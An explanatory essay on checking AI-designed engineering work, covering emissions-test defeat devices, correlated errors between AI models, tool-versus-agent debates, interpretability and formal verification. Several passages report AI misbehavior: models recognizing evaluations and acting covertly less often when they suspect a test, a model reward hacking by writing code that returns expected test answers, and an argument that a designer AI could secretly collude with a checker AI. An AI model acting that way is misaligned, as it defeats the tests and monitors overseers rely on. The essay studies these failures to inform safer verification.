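Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software detected emissions tests. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published speed schedule, so its driver hardly turns the steering wheel. When the software detected a test, it switched on the full emissions controls.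 On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

The laboratory tests measured the right gases accurately and would have caught a car with a broken catalytic converter. But repeating the tests would never have exposed these cars, for which b was 100%. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted what the software did only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

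The people responsible knew about the test and had a reason to defeat it, but the car needed only a few sensors and some simple rules. A bent-wire antenna can't defeat a test this way, because it has nothing that could detect a test chamber or change its shape. But a chip could contain a circuit that acts only on one particular 64-bit input, and a year of random testing at a billion inputs a second would have about a 0.17% chance of including that input. A program can often detect a test even more easily, because test computers tend to differ from customers' computers in many small ways.

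### Models that recognize tests

AI companies' own documents show that language models often recognize when they are being evaluated. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a safety report published with the model, Anthropic says that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. When researchers suppressed patterns in the network that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests.

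In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported training two models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. In tests, the training reduced one model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But it also made the models more likely to reason that they might be in a test, and they acted covertly less often when they reasoned this way. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

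By 2026, the problem had begun to limit what outside evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found no serious misconduct in preliminary tests, but that the model very often said it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought its results would show little without substantial further experiments.

These findings concern the models' own behavior, mostly in artificial situations, and a model that recognizes a test may have no tendency to exploit it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) gives more direct evidence about the products a model designs. That model sometimes wrote programs that returned the answers the tests expected without solving the general problem. Training that rewards passing tests is enough to produce this behavior, even if the model has no hidden aim. Tests the model has not seen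 would quickly expose such a program, but they may not expose a product that can detect tests in general.

### Faults shared by many designs

If many companies use the same AI model, one weakness in the model could affect all their products. Suppose 10,000 products each have a 1% chance of a certain fault. If the faults are independent, about 100 products will have it. If the fault depends entirely on the model they share, there is a 99% chance that none will have it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but a shared fault may cause a hospital's backup pump to fail at the same time as its main pump.

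Separate designers can also make the same mistakes without sharing anything obvious. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written by students at two American universities. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first passed 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, 23 versions succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those tests, eight versions failed.

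The common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities, so the teaching at one university can't explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. Cosines hardly change near 0 degrees, so the cosines of two slightly different angles can round to the same value. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

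Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat with AI agents supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

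The most common mistake was again geometric. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which may be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

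Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could outvote. Without it, single programs averaged 173 failures. About 32% of the groups still failed some tests, roughly 416 on average, because at least two members gave wrong answers on the same inputs.

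Using different AI models reduces the overlap in failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or instructions.

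Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

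Checking one AI model's work with another is less reliable when both make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated less accurate models. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. The danger is greater if one agent writes both a program and its tests. An agent that uses the wrong circle in the program will probably use the same circle to calculate the expected answers, so the program will pass.

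Comparing many answers may not reveal the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%.

### AI that only designs or advises

Some researchers hope to avoid the danger of unwanted aims by building AI systems that recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this approach in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can but doesn't try to maximize anything in the world.

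*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would do best by some measure, then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Karnofsky's tool gives the user a proposal and a summary of its effects, so that the user can judge it. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might propose killing everyone or curing all diseases, and the user could reject the first plan immediately. An AI system that designs a bracket may resemble this tool because it doesn't build or install anything. But if the design is opaque and the system supplies only a drawing and test results, the user has no summary of effects, which is the part of Karnofsky's proposal that made the tool safer.

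Karnofsky also expected that advanced AI would normally be built as tools. As *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that this was not obviously how people would or should build it, and the essayist Gwern argued that tools would be less intelligent and efficient than agents. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested are evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, at least for software. Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people could misuse even a safe tool, and that a system's answers might manipulate its users.

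In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a large set of AI services with limited tasks and objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. Some services could propose designs and others could criticize them. He argues that engineers could prevent collusion by keeping the systems different and restricting their communication. He does not dismiss the danger from agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated." The evidence on shared errors raises a different difficulty for his plan, since critics can miss the designer's mistake without colluding.

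*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes another alternative, called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also estimate how likely another AI system's proposal is to cause harm, which would give engineers a second opinion on an opaque design from a system with no stake in the result. But they would still need evidence that its probabilities were accurate for unfamiliar designs, and they would have to ask about the right kinds of harm.

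Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that restricting a superhuman system to advice would not make it safe enough for the most important tasks. He calls an output "pivotal" if it is powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. If people can't already produce such an output, it must rely on facts they don't have, so they can't work out all of its effects. No test of the system's behavior can settle whether it is deceiving them. If people fully understood a system's proposals in some field, he argues, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field.

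His analogy is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study the design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they didn't know. They could test it by holding a hand in front of it, but they would not think to ask what the refrigerant might do if it leaked. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants around 1930 did understand how the machines worked, but even so, nobody knew until the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

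MIRI's essay also rejects relying on a second superhuman system as a checker, because the designer could promise the checker a share of the benefits, perhaps through something hidden in the design that only the checker would recognize. This argument is more speculative than the evidence on shared errors. It requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences cannot do.

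His claim about pivotal outputs doesn't apply to everything a superhuman designer might produce. Few engineering designs are meant to decide the world's future, and engineers can verify many of them without predicting everything they might do. But he also observes that nobody could fully check the plans of a hostile person as intelligent as themselves. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years, which supports this milder point.

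### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many hopes for delegating work to AI rest on the idea that checking a result is easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how far this generalizes.

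In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives an example of a problem where checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this is less promising against an adversary, who would look for programs that seem fine to the customer but aren't. He also pointed out that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because verification has to cover every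 possible input.

Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, where an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once it has been pointed out, and that AI systems could point flaws out. He cited a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior, in which he found that laypeople could recognize the tricks soon after seeing them explained. Another participant objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain.

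Wentworth doubted Christiano's evidence, because people would rarely notice the flaws that are hardest to confirm. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognize, or asking people to create such flaws. This experiment would be useful for AI-made designs, because it would measure how good a flaw-finding system's explanations must be before engineers can act on them.

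In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He believes that most objects in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, so their makers had no reason to improve them. A commenter replied that when he researched popular products, he more often found clever features he had missed. Wentworth thinks people could test his belief, but only by studying many products at considerable cost.

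Christiano's comparison could be right and still not be enough for safety. If designing a chip takes 1,000 days and checking it takes 10, checking is a hundred times easier, but the customer still needs to know how many dangerous faults a ten-day check would miss. That number depends heavily on the product.

An antenna fits Christiano's view well. The Ames group searched millions of candidates, whereas a chamber test measures the finished antenna directly. Gain can't change abruptly with direction, so even a superhuman designer would have little room to hide a weakness between closely spaced readings. A weakness would be easier to hide in properties the chamber test doesn't cover, such as how the metal ages in orbit.

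Wentworth's point about every possible input is decisive against random testing of a chip's logic, but not against equivalence checking. Checking the circuit against a trusted version would expose even the rare 64-bit trigger. But if the agent that designed the circuit also wrote the reference version, the check proves only that the two circuits match.

Programs fit Wentworth's view best. He describes hiring a contractor who returns a large piece of code. To prove that the code does what he wants, he would first have to state what he wants in a formal language, which he expects to take at least as much work as writing the code. Wei observes that people can quickly check whether a website works, but they learn little about its security that way, as the results of Wu and colleagues showed.

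Customers can still follow Christiano's advice and return any program that is too hard to check. With ordinary software, they may lose little by doing this, since a plainer version will often do the same job. They would lose more with wireless chips like Princeton's, because much of the chips' performance comes from patterns that no engineer would have drawn.

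## What an explanation of the design adds

A customer who receives a design that is too hard to check could ask for an explanation of it instead of sending it back. The explanation doesn't affect whether the design meets its requirements, but it lets engineers infer more from the tests they have run.

### What a rationale tells an engineer

Engineers who know why a design works can predict how it will behave in conditions they have not tested. They can also rule out designs they have never simulated, as the symmetry argument did for four-armed ST5 antennas.

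A rationale also suggests ways the design could fail. If a rubber ring seals a joint because it springs back when squeezed, an engineer knows to ask what happens when the rubber is cold, old or soaked in solvent.

An explanation of the design also shows which changes are safe. A pipe may have thick walls because the supplier stocked nothing thinner, or because the fluid inside will slowly corrode the metal. In both cases a thinner pipe would pass a pressure test when new, but it would be a safe replacement only in the first.

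Finally, someone who can explain every part but one knows which part to investigate. That part may be harmless, like a spare bolt hole, or it may perform a function that is not in the specification. Removing it without investigation would be rash. Thompson's circuit, for example, relied on cells that had no visible connection to its output.

Even without a rationale, an engineer can get some of this information from a good simulator. For example, she can thin the simulated pipe and see what happens. But she has to think of trying that first, and the simulator has to model corrosion.

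### Whether a good record is enough

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Zittrain (2022) compares using an answer without an explanation to taking out a loan. His example is aspirin, which people used for most of a century before scientists could explain how it worked. He thinks such loans are often worth taking, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism. But he worries that the debts add up, especially now that machine learning produces unexplained answers in so many fields.

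Knowing how things work helps predict how they will interact. Twenty drugs can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and if nobody knows how any of them works, any combination could have an unexpected effect. Knowing the mechanisms narrows the search for dangerous combinations. For example, two drugs that both thin the blood are an obvious risk together. Engineers have the same difficulty predicting interactions in a machine with twenty parts they don't understand. Zittrain recommends keeping track of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the most dangerous ones.

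Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that a person can be justified in believing the result of a large computer simulation without an explanation of it, even though nobody can follow every step. Under their view, computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if the result came from a reliable process, one that gives true results most of the time. They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who pointed out that a good espresso makes another good one likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

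They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result
- the past successes and failures of the techniques involved
- the judgment of experts, which they consider weak on its own

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher. The agreement therefore supports the predicted timing more than the predicted size. They also require reasons to think that each source of evidence is itself reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view from simulations to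 algorithms in general.

Computational reliabilism fits the way NASA accepted the evolved antenna. But it is a theory about when someone may believe a result, and safety usually requires more than reasonable belief. If 99 of a generator's last 100 brackets held, an engineer can reasonably believe that the next one will hold, but a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still too high for her to let people stand under it.

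The bioethicist Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, he points to lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabilizer for decades although nobody can explain why it works. He also argues that rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain their results. For example, doctors had expected certain drugs to save lives after heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

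London's argument gives less support to opaque engineering designs, because he contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where theory is more complete. His critics also doubt that trials of AI systems are as informative as trials of drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a machine-learning model may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city, whereas drug results are often said to carry over. A bracket is more like a drug in this respect, because it responds to a given load in the same way everywhere, but a program that controls a machine, like medical AI, may receive different inputs at each site.

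Designs that people can explain also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the feature at fault had a clear purpose. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if the software moved the nose without cause, but had not simulated the sensor fault, which also set off several other warnings in the cockpit.

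The rationale made it obvious to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong, but it did not ensure that engineers tested the answer properly. It was more useful after the crashes. Because engineers knew what the software was for and what had triggered it, they could change it to compare two sensors and limit how far it moved the nose. With an opaque controller, they would have had much less reason to believe that a repair had removed the cause.

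### Explanations found afterwards

People have explained some opaque results after accepting them. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that builds a program one processor instruction at a time. It receives rewards for correct outputs and for short or fast programs. Its program for sorting three numbers uses 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program, and its program for sorting five uses 42 instead of 46.

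The researchers then worked out where the savings came from. In the three-number program, one step must put the smallest of the numbers A, B and C first. The human version finds the smallest of all three, but AlphaDev's version only compares A with B. This is enough because an earlier step put B and C in order, so C can't be smaller than B.

Given 5, 2 and 7, AlphaDev's step correctly returns 2, 5 and 7. But a programmer might copy the step into a program that doesn't put B and C in order first. Given 5, 7 and 2, the step would return 5, 7 and 5, losing the 2. The human version would return 2, 7 and 5, which is out of order but keeps all three numbers.

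Programmers could confirm that the original program worked by testing it, without this explanation. The program only compares and moves numbers, so its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers have just 13 possible orders, counting ties, and a test can cover them all. The explanation helped programmers see where else they could use the shortcut. Mankowitz and colleagues note that the same arrangement of steps occurs in sorting programs of various sizes. AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers are now part of a standard library for the programming language C++.

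Krenn had a similar experience with MELVIN, an early program of his for designing quantum experiments. He told Live Science that once his team understood one of its solutions, they were "immediately able to generalize" it.

The gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn and colleagues published in *Physical Review X* in 2025 were harder to explain. Their software started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, the smallest version of which had up to 187 adjustable values. To simplify a result, the researchers made each optical element as transparent or as reflective as possible. If the detector's sensitivity hardly changed, they kept the new setting, which often let them remove the element. This procedure typically eliminated most of the lasers.

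The researchers could then guess what the remaining parts did and check the guesses in the simulator. One design, meant to detect exploding stars, contains two 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the pressure of a laser beam to move them. The researchers thought this movement amplified the signal, so they simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed that the movement made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little noise.

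Understanding the designs also helped the team fix a problem. The search had left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings, and the researchers later found that this noise was unacceptably high in designs with very short spaces between mirrors. A longer space allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized the designs again.

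An explanation can also expose a design that exploits its test. The software scored each detector at 100 frequencies. When it used fewer, it found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. Anyone who knew why such a detector got an excellent score would see that it was nearly useless at the frequencies in between.

Most of the designs remain unexplained. Krenn and colleagues explain three of about 50 in detail. One of the three, a detector for studying the aftermath of neutron star collisions, is a simplified version with half the sensitivity of the original. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the software's techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers. The detectors also exist only in simulation, so even the explained ones have not been physically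 tested.

### An AI designer's account of its own design

A general AI model can write an explanation of its design on request. The explanation may say why the design works, why the model chose it, or both. Engineers can check an explanation of why the design works as they would check a colleague's reasoning, without trusting the model. The model's reasons for choosing the design are much harder to check, because nobody can read them from its network. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls this problem inference opacity. The model's account of its reasons could therefore be plausible but wrong.

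An explanation becomes useful evidence if it makes predictions that could fail. Suppose a model's explanation is that a rib stops a bracket from buckling sideways. Removing the rib in a simulator should greatly reduce the sideways load the bracket can bear but hardly change its vertical stiffness. An engineer might expect this result with 95% probability if the explanation is right and 20% if it is wrong. Seeing it would multiply the odds that the explanation is right by 95/20, or 4.75. Three independent successes like this would multiply the odds by about 107. If the explanation had been only that the rib "improves overall performance", almost any result would have fitted it, and the odds would barely have changed.

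The engineer should choose the predictions herself, because those the model supplies might all be ones it has already simulated. Even then, a correct explanation may be incomplete. Volkswagen could have truthfully told regulators how its emissions controls worked without mentioning the software that detected when a car was being tested.

An engineer can check an explanation for omissions by giving it, without the design, to another engineer and asking her to build something from it. If her version performs about as well, the explanation probably covers most of what makes the design good. The customer can then use her version, which won't contain any feature the explanation left out. If it performs much worse, part of the design's success is still unexplained, as with the neutron-star detector that lost half its sensitivity when the researchers simplified it. The method is practical for a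 sorting routine, but probably not for a wireless chip whose performance depends on the exact pattern of hundreds of metal tiles.

### Reading a model's internal activity

To find out why a model chose a design, researchers would have to look inside its network. Interpretability researchers attempt this, but some have recently lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and toward solving specific safety problems.

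*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change by Anthropic's team. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

These tools are becoming more important because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An engineer who reads a model's notes on a design may therefore learn less about how the model arrived at it.

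The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding networks in detail. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of network increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions of neurons could predict when they would be active. Outsiders can't tell whether the same methods would work on leading companies' models, because those companies don't publish their designs.

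For engineering, such tools may be most useful for detecting a model that is deliberately hiding a fault, since the model could design the fault so that the tests miss it. They would help much less with accidental faults, because even a monitor that read a model's reasoning perfectly would not reveal a weakness the model had overlooked.

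## Checking AI-made designs by proof

In digital circuits and software, engineers can prove that a design behaves correctly for every possible input, which rules out many of the faults that an AI designer overlooked. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at the design, just as the proof of a conjecture about knots didn't depend on the neural network that led to it.

### How equivalence checking works

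Equivalence checking compares two circuits, usually a trusted version and a rewrite of it. The software connects them so that both receive the same inputs. For each pair of corresponding outputs, it adds a gate that outputs 1 if the two differ. It combines the outputs of these gates into a single signal, which is 1 if any pair differs. A solver then searches for an input that makes this signal 1. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

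A small part of an adder shows how this works. An adder goes through two binary numbers column by column, as a person does on paper. In each column it adds the bits a and b to the carry c from the previous column, and passes on a carry of 1 if at least two of the three are 1. Designers can calculate the new carry in either of these ways:

ab + c(a XOR b)

ab + c(a OR b)

Here ab means "a and b", and the plus sign means "or". XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is.

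| a | b | c | a XOR b | a OR b | ab + c(a XOR b) | ab + c(a OR b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas use different gates but give the same output for all eight input combinations. XOR and OR differ only when a and b are both 1, and then the term ab makes the carry 1.

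A solver can reach this result without going through the rows. The two carries can differ only if a XOR b differs from a OR b, which requires a and b to both be 1. But then ab is 1, which makes both carries 1, so they never differ. Deductions like this let the software compare two 64-bit adders without trying all 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of numbers. The software also looks for matching signals inside the two circuits. Once it has proved that the carries out of the first column always agree, it can treat them as one signal and go on to the second column, which splits the problem into 64 small ones.

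Multipliers are much harder to compare, because two multipliers with different layouts may have few matching signals inside. The solver may then run out of time and give no answer rather than a wrong one.

The proof doesn't show which version is better. An OR gate is usually smaller than an XOR gate, but the adder needs a XOR b anyway to calculate the sum, so the first formula may take up less space overall. Engineers estimate area, speed and power separately, and can accept an improvement without knowing the reason. Nvidia has used reinforcement learning to design adders that its chief scientist, Bill Dally, called "bizarre". *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that one 64-bit adder took 25% less area than an equivalent from standard design software. An engineer who can't follow such a circuit can still use software to compare it with the textbook column-by-column version.

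A completed proof also avoids the selection effect. A circuit that is wrong for even one input fails the check, so it can't pass by luck, however many candidates the search tries. The selection effect can still distort the estimates of area and power.

### OpenAI's chip designs

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes work on its own Jalapeño chip, AMD's processors and two open-source processor cores. The models worked on register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. Other software later turns it into logic gates.

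The models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives improvements of up to 14% in measures of power, performance and area, though engineers had already heavily optimized the blocks. OpenAI said this was about a year's normal progress in less than five months. The models used Synopsys software to check that their changes preserved the original behavior and to compare the trade-offs. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and has added others to the files for future versions. AMD also confirmed improvements of less than 10% in blocks of its next flagship central processor.

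The 14% is the best result for a single block, so the whole processor will improve by less. AMD's engineers can rely on the behavior check without trusting the model, as long as they keep the original code as the reference and repeat the check themselves on the final version.

OpenAI's models had worked on Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models, since early 2025. Most of the chip's work is arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and delivered its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit.

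The faster multiplier would fail a simple cycle-by-cycle comparison, because its answer appears one cycle earlier than the old multiplier's. Engineers have to tell the software to compare each new output with the output the old design produces one cycle later. They must also check that the surrounding circuits expect the earlier answer. The proof's value depends on the quality of these instructions, which people or an AI system must write.

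Jalapeño has since been manufactured. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports measurements for three publicly available language models. At peak throughput, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as the comparison systems, and it responded 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. It drew at most 550 watts in these tests, below its 700-watt rating. Outsiders also tested the chip. In *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), Shan, Xie and Nanos describe visiting OpenAI's laboratories and running their own benchmark.

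These results cover the whole chip, including its memory, network and software, so they don't show how much the AI-made circuits contributed. To measure that directly, engineers would have to build a second chip with the original circuits. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the circuit improvements while testing the first chips, which is good evidence that the circuits work.

A working chip is weaker evidence that the arithmetic is always right. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, because a table inside the chip lacked a few entries. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. A benchmark with language models could easily miss such a fault, because these models tolerate small arithmetic errors. An equivalence check against a correct divider would have found the Pentium fault.

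### Designs with no earlier version

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores that use RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions. The models had to make each existing core faster and, in a separate task, write a new core from a natural-language specification. The tests included 9,881 scored runs. For both cores, all five models scored higher at writing a new core than at improving the existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at improving the existing cores. When it worked from the specification, it averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

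The new cores scored higher but would not necessarily make better products. As 凤凰网 explains, a model working from the specification could leave out features such as performance counters, which record how a program uses the processor, or some additional instructions. Leaving these out can make a core simpler and faster. An equivalence check against the original core would expose a missing counter at the first instruction that reads it. OpenAI plans to add stricter functional requirements, a limit on area, and timing checks after physical design.

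When there is no original design to compare with, engineers need another complete description. RISC-V has a formal description of what each instruction must do, so engineers can use software to try to prove that a new processor core follows it. That proof would cover the results of instructions, but not how quickly the core runs them or whether it leaks secret data.

An AI model is likely to miss requirements that nobody writes down. *Unsaid, Unsafe* (2026) tested five models on circuit-design tasks with unstated security obligations. With plain instructions, one model produced working SystemVerilog code in 81.6% of attempts, but code that was both working and secure in only 9.8%. Prompts based on a public catalogue of weaknesses raised the share of designs that were both working and secure to 59.8%, but lowered the share that worked to 69.8%. If engineers adopted one of the working but insecure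 circuits as the reference, rewrites with the same weakness could pass equivalence checking.

### Proofs about software

Programs are especially hard to test. Engineers have long been able to prove facts about them, but the work has been very expensive. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

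AI models have made such proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, for instance to read a compressed file.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs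 at about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

Claude could not prove an unsafe library safe, so its attempts also exposed faults. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

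The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the system meets its specification, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash with a memory error, so a library that returned the wrong answer could still pass. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a program called a proof checker can check them. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than human-written code without one.

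People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem takes one line to state, so mathematicians can easily confirm that Claude proved the right thing. But a full specification of an operating system or a processor may run to thousands of lines, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof worthless.

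### Ways a proved design can fail

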